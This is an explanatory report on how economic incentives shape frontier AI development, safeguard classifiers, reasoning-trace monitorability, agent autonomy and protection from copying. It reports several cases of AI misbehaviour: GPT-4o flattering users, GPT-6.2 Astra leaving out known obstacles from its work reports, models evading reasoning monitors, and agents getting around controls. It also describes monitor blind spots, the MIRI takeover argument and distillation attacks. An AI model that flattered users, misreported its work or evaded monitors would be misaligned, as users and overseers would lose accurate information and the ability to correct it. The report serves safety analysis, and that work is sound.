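# How economic incentives shape the design, sale and protection of AI systems, and what this means for AI risk

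## Why AI companies' incentives matter to arguments about risk

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, largely as a business. Their costs, customers, rivals, investors and legal exposure affect which systems they build, when they release them and what they keep secret. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much this matters. Some see commercial pressure as a main source of danger, because a company collects the revenue from a powerful system while other people suffer much of the harm if it goes wrong. Others think the danger comes from the technology itself and would exist no matter who built it. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how companies make AI models, what the models cost and how easily others can copy them.

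### Expensive to make, cheap to copy

These models are networks of simple connected units, loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In training, the developer (the company that makes the model) runs huge amounts of text, images and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes an error. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review produced by more than 100 experts under a mandate from the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

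Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights. Running the model to answer a question is called inference, and it uses computing power every time. A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send questions to the model and get answers back. A company that builds a product this way is a deployer. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights, known as releasing open weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model.

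A frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general capability for its time, costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year, as they have since 2020. The full cost of development is higher still. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs for its released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and basic research. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for 22.6% and 12.3% of R&D computing spending.

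This split explains why secrecy is worth so much. Whoever obtains the weights can run the model without having paid to train it. But most of the money went on finding out what works, and a rival who learns this can skip the experiments and, as Denain and Wu point out, reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. It is less clear how often this happens. Companies that learn from the leaders would be expected to spend a larger share of their budget on final runs, but MiniMax does and Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Rivals still catch up fast, by whatever route. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026.

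The same large upfront cost makes scale valuable. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $20 a year to run for each customer. The developer must recover $1,020 from each customer if it has one million of them, but only $40 if it has 50 million. This favours low prices, rapid growth and an industry with few firms, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) compares the business to software for these reasons. The paper also warns that the comparison would fail if developers moved most of their computing power from training to inference, since each customer would then cost more to serve.

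Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That left about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. The outlet estimates that training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion. Few companies can spend this much, so according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a few companies will probably dominate decisions about developing and deploying general-purpose AI.

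### A release that pays and does harm

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who made the decision. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses car brakes as an example. Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a part that could lengthen stopping distances, and a crash could have injured pedestrians who had never bought a Volkswagen. Drivers can put pressure on a carmaker by refusing to buy a car with bad brakes, but pedestrians don't have that option because they aren't the ones buying the car.

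The same gap can arise with an AI model, as in this example with invented figures. A developer has finished a model that will earn it $100 million and give customers $60 million of value beyond what they pay. There is a 2% chance that criminals will use the model for an attack that costs outsiders $10 billion, an expected harm of $200 million. The developer could spend $30 million on safeguards (training, filters and monitoring meant to prevent harmful use) that would cut the chance to 0.5%.

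| | Release now | Release with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit | $100m | $70m |
| Customers' gain beyond the price | $60m | $60m |
| Expected harm to outsiders | −$200m | −$50m |
| Total for society | −$40m | $80m |

Society gains $120 million if the developer spends the $30 million. The developer, if it looks only at the first row, keeps the money.

The developer's choice depends on the share of the harm, *s*, that it expects to bear through damages, fines and lost business. In millions of dollars, immediate release is worth 100 − 200*s* to the developer, and release with safeguards is worth 70 − 50*s*. The two are equal when *s* is 0.2, so a developer that expects to bear more than a fifth of the harm will add the safeguards out of self-interest. If work on the safeguards causes a delay that hands $30 million of profit to a rival, the value of release with safeguards falls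 to 40 − 50*s* and the threshold doubles to two fifths. Society loses little from the delay, because the rival earns what the developer forgoes, but the developer bases its decision on its own gains and losses.

Those accounts also omit the $60 million that customers gain, so a company may shelve a model that would have been worth releasing. Most writers on AI worry about the opposite error, that a company will release a model that should have been shelved. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the defining market failure for policymakers is that companies deploying unverified agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) keep the gains and leave society with the systemic risk.

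### The central claim and the technical objection

The argument that incentives matter to AI risk can now be set out in steps.

1. How much harm AI does depends on which systems developers build, how they release them and who outside the company can inspect them.
2. Developers settle these matters largely by what they expect to gain or lose.
3. Their gains and losses leave out much of what other people gain or lose.
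4. So developers will sometimes take risks that society as a whole would refuse, and a change in what they stand to gain or lose would change the risk.

Step 1 has good support. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models with added safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The same weights without those safeguards would have posed a different risk. Inspection matters too, because developers publish only part of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up and their models' results in internal tests. Withholding some of this information protects trade secrets or security. But researchers have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, and an outsider who cannot learn what the data contained has trouble checking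 whether a developer did this.

Step 2 is a simplification. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, though they say they don't believe this. They treat the assumption as a kind of worst case because founders' and staff's other motives mostly favour caution. They add that treating companies as profit-driven can help make them so.

The more serious objection concerns step 4. Alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, would be a technical problem even under perfect incentives. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades, presents an extreme version of this argument. On MIRI's view, training adjusts weights until the observable behaviour looks right, but gives developers no way to put a particular goal into a system or verify that it is there.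 A system far more capable than people could therefore behave well in every test and pursue something else once it had real power. Tests in a safe setting could not rule this out, because the system would have no real chance to take over there, so developers would have to succeed at the first critical attempt. Even a developer that suffered all the consequences of its mistakes would not know how to prevent this failure, and it would make no difference whether the system was built by a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship.

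Part of this is common ground. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended, explain why a model produced a given output, or give numerical assurances that it will avoid a specific harm. This ignorance can also distort the developer's calculation in the invented case. If the true chance of the attack is 2% but the developer sincerely puts it at 0.2%, the developer will expect $20 million of harm from immediate release, or $5 million with safeguards. Even if it had to pay for all the harm, immediate release would look better, at $80 million against $65 million.

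Better incentives cannot supply knowledge that nobody has, but they do affect whether anyone builds the system before that knowledge exists. A developer that knew alignment was unsolved, and would bear all the harm from failure, would wait. MIRI proposes an enforced worldwide halt, partly because a cautious project that stops alone does nothing to hold back incautious rivals. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 specialists, described this situation as a dangerous externality because developers could earn trillions from AI able to automate the whole economy, and nobody could hold them liable after human extinction. The same expert noted that every developer's employees are in danger from every other developer. But people who would die in the catastrophe already have a strong reason to avoid it. If they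 go ahead, they may think the chance is tiny, or they may expect someone else to go ahead regardless. Incentives explain that expectation much better than they explain a belief that the chance is tiny.

Financial incentives also affect how much work goes into the technical problem of making AI safe. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), there is reason to suspect that too little safety research gets done, because it is expensive at the outset and its results also benefit rivals who did not pay for it. MIRI notes that OpenAI announced a team for aligning superhuman systems in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later, after resignations and a complaint from its leader, Jan Leike, that the company had badly under-resourced it. Yet MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would solve the problem, partly because so many people would have strong incentives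 to oversell their favourite proposals.

The objection seems strongest against the hope of controlling systems far beyond human ability. It seems much weaker when the danger is people misusing a model that is no harder to understand than today's, because imperfect safeguards against misuse already exist, and whether a developer pays for them is largely an economic decision.

### Markets, courts and regulators

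Companies in most industries invest in the safety of their products. Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, attribute this to market forces, liability law and regulation, and argue that each is weaker in AI.

Market forces encourage safety when buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Buyers then pay less for the unsafe product or don't buy it, and its maker loses sales and reputation. Buyers of AI have trouble telling the difference. They cannot examine the product, just as airline passengers cannot examine aviation software, and even experts struggle to explain what a neural network does. Customers could wait to see which models fail, but they would learn this only after a failure that may have harmed someone else and may be irreversible.

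Liability law makes a company pay for harm it has caused, but this works only if someone can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford to pay. Askell and colleagues give the example of declining trust in online sources, which is so diffuse that it would be difficult to hold any one company accountable. Future generations also cannot sue, and a disaster might cause more damage than a company and its insurer could pay for.

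Regulation requires officials who understand the technology, and a developer that dislikes one country's rules can generally move to another. In 2019, Askell and colleagues also noted that little regulation aimed at AI existed, but that is now out of date. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks and for the reporting of incidents. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to assess in detail what such laws had changed.

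Competition also gives companies a reason to cut safety work for speed when the first to market gains most, and they may all end up with riskier systems than any of them wanted. Economists have modelled this dynamic formally. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from being early, do not race to the bottom in the same way. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies bear more of the cost of failure. They concede that their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to moving first, and that latecomers do better in many markets.

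Drawing on later literature, Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that private firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms from AI fall on third parties. Their example is sexual imagery made without consent, which causes psychological and social harm to victims who may not be customers of any company involved. They add that a company that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to a less careful rival, and that governments face a similar choice between domestic capability and caution.

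All this establishes which way incentives push companies, but not how strongly, and companies' behavior fits the theory only loosely. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. These frameworks give little weight to non-consensual imagery, as the theory would predict, but they concentrate on biological weapons and cyberattacks, even though the victims of all three are mostly not customers.

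Competition need not reduce safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one developer sells a language model to several competing deployers. Competition generally leads the deployers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer may invest too little, because it is not paid for the full value of its safety work. If real markets resemble this supply chain, the shortfall in safety investment is at the company that trains the language model.

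## How computing costs and customer demand shape model design

Developers determine much of a model's safety long before they set a release date. They decide how large the model is, how much it writes while working on a problem, how far it can act without asking anyone, and which behaviour its training rewards. Computing costs and customer demand influence each of these choices, and can make the model safer or less safe.

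### What an answer costs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, it performs about two arithmetic operations per token for every active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for that token. The rule leaves out some computation, especially in very long conversations, but it is good enough for comparing designs.

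A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token, so most of the parameters are unused at any moment. The sizes in this table are invented.

| | Parameters stored | Active per token | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 400 billion | 400 billion | 800 billion |
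| Mixture-of-experts model | 400 billion | 40 billion | 80 billion |
| Small distilled model | 4 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |

Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. A 1,000-token answer from the dense model takes two seconds of chip time and costs about 0.17 cents. The mixture-of-experts model produces the same answer for a tenth of that. These small costs add up when a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer and answers a billion questions a day. The dense model then costs about $18 million a day to run, and the mixture-of-experts model about $1.8 million.

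In practice the saving is smaller, because arithmetic is only part of the cost. For either model, the chips must hold all 400 billion parameters in memory and read parameters from memory to use them. Developers process many users' tokens together in a batch so that the cost of each read is shared. But different tokens use different experts, so with a large batch the chips still read most of the mixture-of-experts model. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models serving costs under limits on memory and on the network between chips, and calculates which combinations of price and speed a developer can reach. Faster answers cost more per token, so a developer also has to judge how long its customers are willing to wait.

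The small model in the table is made by distillation, which means its developer trains it on the outputs of a larger model. It acquires some of the larger model's abilities at a fraction of the running cost, but it will fail at harder problems. The developer can then use a router, a program that estimates each request's difficulty and sends the easy ones to the small model. If 80% of requests go to the small model and the rest to the mixture-of-experts model, the average falls from 80 billion operations per token to 22.4 billion. A safety test of the large model would then cover only a fifth of the requests. The small model needs its own tests because it has different weights and may refuse or fail on different requests. Users may not know which model answered them.

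Price competition makes such savings attractive. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that OpenAI has faced growing pressure to make its models more affordable, because cheaper models such as DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 are now good enough for many purposes. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI released in September 2026, cost less to run on a standard set of benchmark tasks than Anthropic's Fable 5.1, its main rival, but 50% more than OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol.

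### Safeguards use the same chips

A developer can check its traffic with a classifier, a model that reads a conversation and estimates whether it is dangerous. As a rule of thumb, a classifier with a quarter of the active parameters of the model it guards adds roughly a quarter to inference costs if it reads everything that model reads and writes. Anthropic similarly reports that using the small Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the traffic of Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises inference costs by approximately 25%.

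In 2025, Anthropic developed a system for everyday use with one classifier for users' requests and another for the model's answers. According to *Exstill* (2026), which surveys how the large developers screen their traffic, the system cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. But inference took 23.7% more computing power, and the system refused an extra 0.38% of real requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that Anthropic's researchers estimated the computing cost from 1,000 random exchanges on the company's chat service. They worked out how many tokens each classifier would read and write, and added up the cost.

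Anthropic deployed these classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the overhead and the refusals limited how practical they were. The paper's first improvement was a single classifier that reads each answer together with the question. It is better at catching requests disguised as riddles or computer code, but it used about 50% more computing power than the old pair.

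They then split the work between two classifiers. A cheap one, which costs about a third as much to run as the careful one, reads every exchange and sends any that look suspicious, around 10% of traffic, to the careful one. If the careful classifier costs 1 per exchange, the cheap one costs 0.33 and the careful one adds only 0.1 on average, so the cheap one accounts for about 77% of the total. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this split cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

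Most of the remaining cost lay in the first reading, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe, which costs almost nothing to run. A model computes many intermediate numbers while it writes an answer, and the probe takes a weighted sum of some of them to estimate whether the content is harmful, so no second model is needed. The finished system costs a fortieth as much as the single classifier. Anthropic puts the overhead at about 1%, which is consistent with increasing 23.7% by half and dividing by 40 to get 0.9%. The refusal rate is down to 0.05%. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. On a bill of that size, an overhead of 23.7% would come to about $560 million and one of 1% to about $24 million.

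In this case, cost gave the developer a reason to improve a safeguard instead of dropping it, because each percentage point cut from the overhead saves money on all later answers. But the 1% figure covers only classifiers that look for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Monitoring a model for its own misbehaviour is a broader task, and it may involve reading everything the model does over hours of work. With Astra, OpenAI began monitoring all outside use in which the model operates tools, such as a browser or a program. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says only that this comes "with significant compute cost".

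OpenAI also economises on safety checks. Its Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons about whether content breaks the rules, examines only what smaller, faster classifiers select. It sometimes runs separately from the answer so that users do not have to wait, which means a dangerous answer may reach them before the check is finished. *Exstill* argues that nearly every choice in these systems is made to stay within a budget for time and computing, and that each saving brings a loss elsewhere.

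### Whether cost makes reasoning harder to read

Since 2024, leading models have written out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains why. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, probably around 100 in a frontier model. A problem that takes more steps than this needs another pass, so the model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues. Developers adopted the method because it made models more capable. By coincidence it also helped safety, because a person or another model can read the reasoning trace and look for signs of deception or sabotage. (Whether customers can read it is a separate matter, which has to do with copying.)

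Every token of a model's reasoning trace costs money, so developers have a motive to shorten it. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI raised the worry that this could make models harder to monitor. Across 24 test environments, it measured monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and limits on length encourage models to reason less.

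Later experiments suggest that shortening traces does limited damage. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared three training methods that reward short traces in different ways, and tested whether a monitor that saw only the trace could tell that an altered input had changed the model's answer. The monitor mostly still could. Where monitoring did get worse, the loss depended on how much shorter the trace was than the original model's, not on its absolute length. The traces did become less faithful as an account of the answer, mainly because the models' final answers became less consistent.

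Compression can still remove information that a monitor needs. A trace that contains just enough to solve a problem may omit that the model found and used a leaked answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training aimed at monitorability restored much of what models had lost to compression and other pressures, and also improved monitorability in models that had lost none. So a developer that wants short traces can apparently keep them useful for monitoring if it pays for the extra training.

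Choosing a model's size is harder, because a larger model performs more computation per token and can do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at length could often match a larger one reasoning briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power. Using that extra power for longer reasoning by the larger model would produce slightly better results but a less readable system. OpenAI calls what the developer gives up by choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax". Customers who compare price and quality have no reason to accept this tradeoff, because hidden sabotage might hurt anyone and the benefit of catching it doesn't show up in the model's answers.

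Developers would save the most if models didn't write down their reasoning at all. In latent reasoning, a model feeds intermediate results back into itself as long lists of numbers, without first translating them into words. This leaves no readable trace, so monitors would have to examine the numbers or have a program turn them back into text. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested such substitutes on mathematics and question answering, in cases where a model relied on a planted hint without admitting it. How well monitoring worked depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was in words. This is encouraging for developers, who have full access to their models, but less so for outsiders. Reliance on a hint is also much simpler to detect than a plan.

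Mint's *Caution*, an opinion piece from September 2026, reported that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", a way of reasoning more efficiently without writing out every step, and accused OpenAI of choosing a commercial edge over safety. OpenAI did disclose "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), but it maintains that recurrent depth explains little or none of the decrease.

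OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives better evidence for a different cause. Models that predict text better after their first stage of training can solve more problems without written steps, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Later training, including training on text produced by other models, can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning trace contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

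Independent tests support this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. According to a Chinese news account of the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The previous best for any model was about six minutes. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's next model continued the trend and was even better at evading such monitors in some tests.

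Computing costs favour shorter and less readable reasoning, but they do not seem to be the main reason why reasoning traces are losing their value. Developers also want more intelligent models for reasons besides cost, and such models need to write less, so a developer indifferent to computing costs would face much the same decline. Costs matter most in the response to this decline, because the remedies available so far (smaller models, longer traces, extra training, more monitors) all use computing power that could have gone to customers.

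### Tools that act

An AI system used as a tool answers questions and leaves a person to act on the answers. An agent runs programs, edits files or sends messages itself, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Restricting AI to tools seems like an obvious precaution, since a person would decide whether to act on each recommendation.

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools on intelligence, efficiency and economic value. To illustrate the economic advantage, suppose a task takes 20 steps and $2 of computing power. If an employee who costs $60 an hour spends two minutes approving each step, the task costs $42. If the system works alone and the employee checks the result for five minutes, it costs $7. The customer saves $35 and will prefer the agent unless skipping the approvals adds more than $35 to the customer's expected losses, not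 counting losses to other people. If each mistake costs the customer $1,000, that would take one extra mistake in about every 29 tasks.

Letting an AI system choose its own actions also makes it more capable. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and an algorithm strengthens those that score well. The actions can include choosing what to read, deciding how long to work on a problem and using outside software. A system that can do none of this would be worse even at answering questions, so a rival that allows these actions gains a more capable system in addition to the first advantage.

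Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. Earlier writers on superintelligence had mostly imagined a single mind pursuing goals, a model they took from theories of human decision-making. A service, as LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines it, delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Many such services together could do whatever a general intelligence could do, including developing better AI, without any one of them having open-ended goals.

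Drexler accepts that people will want agents and that the AI industry he describes would make them, but he argues that the industry does not need an agent at its centre. Agents could also sell well even if agency is not the source of their intelligence. On one view, a model gets most of its ability from predicting enormous amounts of fixed text, and the capacity to act is a fairly small addition. This view fits reasonably well with OpenAI's finding that better initial training improves what a model can do without writing out intermediate steps.

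The products companies sell in 2026 bear out Gwern's economic prediction. OpenAI presents Astra to business customers as a system that finishes work, such as making spreadsheets and presentations that follow a company's templates, or building, hosting and sharing a website from one prompt. AISI says AI systems increasingly work through long tasks with growing autonomy. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, whose writers regard superintelligence as a mortal danger, says this is happening because agents make business sense and users want them.

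Sales of monitoring products are indirect evidence of the same demand. In September 2026 Inc. Russia reported that companies were giving agents tasks too long and complex for people to follow. The startup investor Y Combinator had funded 106 companies connected with agent monitoring, and three startups in the field, Braintrust, LangChain and Judgment Labs, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. One product, Apollo Research's Watcher, checks a coding agent's actions before the agent takes them. A fast filter passes suspicious actions, such as deleting files without permission, to a more specialised checker, which can block them or ask a person.

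In one respect these products resemble the services Drexler described. A coding agent gets a task, a budget and a set of permissions, and stops when it is done. Separate routers, filters and monitors surround it. But the definition of a service does not limit how large the task, budget or permissions can be, and customers pay more for a system that can take on a larger task. Inc. Russia mentions an incident in which about 12,000 agents coordinated their actions faster than people could register. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of three auditors who investigated it, said there was so much data that nobody could have worked out what happened without help from AI. Each agent may well have had a bounded task, but their combined actions were what mattered for oversight.

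Demand for autonomy removes the cheapest safeguard, a person who checks each step, and creates a market for replacements, which may be weaker. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison points out that a misbehaving model may suspect that another model is monitoring it and try to deceive the monitor, and he says this has already begun. He would rather rely on detailed records of network traffic.

### What users reward

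Payment by consumers shapes how a model treats users more than how autonomously it acts, and the effect depends on the form of payment. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and a long conversation costs the developer 10 cents. Thirty extra conversations cost $3 and bring in no direct revenue, so they are worth encouraging only if they raise the chance of renewal by about 15 percentage points. The most profitable subscriber is satisfied enough to renew but rarely uses the model. With advertising, each message may bring in 1 cent and cost 0.2 cents, so a hundred more messages add 80 cents of profit and the company gains from every extra minute of use. Cheaper inference strengthens this incentive because it raises the profit on each message.

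Companies that sell subscriptions or advertising earn more when users keep coming back, and flattery may bring them back more effectively than candour. A user who hears from a chatbot that a bad business plan is brilliant will probably enjoy the conversation. The damage comes later, and the user may never trace it to the chatbot.

User ratings bring this preference directly into training, as happened with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, and users found that it flattered them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500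 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI explained the cause in unusual detail. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

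An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. A candid answer gets 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one gets 0.7 for quality and 0.9 for user approval. If user approval has weight *w* and quality has weight 1 − *w*, the candid answer scores 0.9 − 0.4*w* and the flattering one 0.7 + 0.2*w*. The flattering answer scores higher when *w* exceeds one third. If *w* starts at zero and rises by 0.15 at a time, the first two increases look harmless because the candid answer still scores higher. The third takes *w* to 0.45, and training starts to favour flattery.

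OpenAI's decision to launch the new version of GPT-4o is more revealing than the training error. The model did well in automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call". In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

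None of this proves that OpenAI wanted longer sessions or more revenue. OpenAI mentioned neither in its account, and a developer with no commercial interest might also have treated ratings as a sign of quality. But the account is OpenAI's own, and an honest mistake is the explanation that reflects best on the company. The episode does show that users' approval can lead a model away from their interests, and that a company can then decide to release the model because users approve of it. Lawsuits over chatbot design have since brought the question of motive before the courts.

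OpenAI corrected the problem within days, which suggests that market pressure can also discourage flattery. But this flattery was crude enough for users to notice and complain about. They might have mistaken a milder version for friendliness, and reading the model's reasoning would not necessarily have exposed it, since a task about flattery produced one of the weakest results in OpenAI's monitorability tests later that year. After the episode, OpenAI promised to test for flattery before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials go well.

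### Customers who pay for reliability

Business customers have reasons to want models that don't flatter them. A company that uses a model to review its code loses money if the model praises faulty code, and it can often check the review by running the program instead of relying on employees' opinions. A company that gives an agent access to its files or accounts has even more to lose. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with the predecessor.

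These are safety improvements in the ordinary sense, and buyers of agents would also ask for them. The market works here because the paying customer is the one who would suffer the damage. The growth of the monitoring startups shows that some customers will pay separately for safety, even when the developer has already supplied some. This also fits Tsoy's result for competing deployers.

A bank wants an agent that won't tamper with its accounts, but it gains little when the same model refuses to help a stranger build a weapon, and unnecessary refusals in its own work are a nuisance. Business demand therefore gives developers only a weak reason to pay for the classifiers described above, and it also gives them a reason to make those classifiers refuse less.

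Customers can also reward only the reliability they can observe. According to the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. When an agent leaves out an obstacle, the task looks finished to the customer, who would have to do some of the checking they bought the agent to avoid in order to find the omission.

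## How companies protect their models from copying

A developer that sells AI agents has to recover the cost of the research behind them. A rival that gets the same abilities without paying for that research can charge less. The rival might steal the model's weights, learn the methods that produced them, or train its own model to imitate the original's answers. Developers try to prevent all three, and some of their precautions also keep outsiders from checking how the models behave.

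### What the law protects

Copyright protects what people write, draw or compose, including the training code that a developer's engineers wrote. But an algorithm sets the model's weights, and US law gives no copyright to a work without a human author. The developer could argue that its engineers are the authors because they chose the data and the method, but that would be hard to win, since effort and expense alone do not earn copyright. Even if the developer won, copyright could stop a rival from copying the file of weights, but not from training a different network to give similar answers.

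Patents protect inventions, usually for 20 years, but the inventor must publish how the invention works. US courts reject patents on abstract ideas and on mathematics that merely runs on a computer, so a model's weights, which are a long list of numbers, are unlikely to qualify. A training method is more likely to, but the patent would reveal it to every competitor, including those in countries where the patent does not apply. A rival that used the method inside its own data centre would also be hard to catch. Patents take years to obtain, while rivals catch up within months.

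US trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It suits model weights and training methods fairly well because it requires no registration and has no fixed end. It covers theft, bribery and breach of confidence, but it does not stop a rival from making the same discovery independently or by studying a product it obtained lawfully. Protection ends when the secret becomes public, so developers have a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to publish little about their data and methods.

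Contracts give developers some protection against copying. Their terms of use generally forbid customers to train competing models on the answers, and Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an industry body that leading developers founded, says that copying often breaches such terms. But a customer who signed up from abroad under a false name is hard to sue, and the terms don't bind a company that buys other people's chat logs, because it never agreed to them. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought such logs. This trade is hard to stop because the conversations come from legitimate users.

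### Guarding the weights

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the most complete kind of copy. The thief gets all the model's abilities, can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and can run it without the developer's filters. At one byte per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A developer can limit how many employees have access to the weights and how fast data can leave the machines that store them. With a limit of one megabyte a second, copying the 400 gigabytes would take more than four days, which gives security staff some time to notice.

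The developer and the public both want to prevent this theft, but the developer's losses may be only part of the total harm. Suppose a theft has a 5% chance of happening and would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business. The developer should be willing to pay up to $50 million to rule it out. If the thief's use of the model would also cost outsiders $5 billion, ruling it out is worth up to $300 million to society as a whole.

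### How distillation works

A rival can copy much of what a model does without seeing its weights by using distillation, the same technique developers use to make cheaper versions of their own models. The rival's model is the student and the original is the teacher. CNAS, a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI offers business customers tools for distillation (CNAS, 2026). Developers call it adversarial distillation when someone distills their models without permission.

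The distiller first writes questions that call for the skills it wants, such as repairing faulty code, and sends them to the teacher. It collects the answers and discards the bad ones. Then it trains the student to reproduce the rest. At each point in an answer, the student has the question and the answer so far, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Let *p*₁ be the probability it gives to the token the teacher actually wrote first, *p*₂ the probability for the second, and so on up to *p*ₙ for the last. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

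*L* = −(1/*n*)(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

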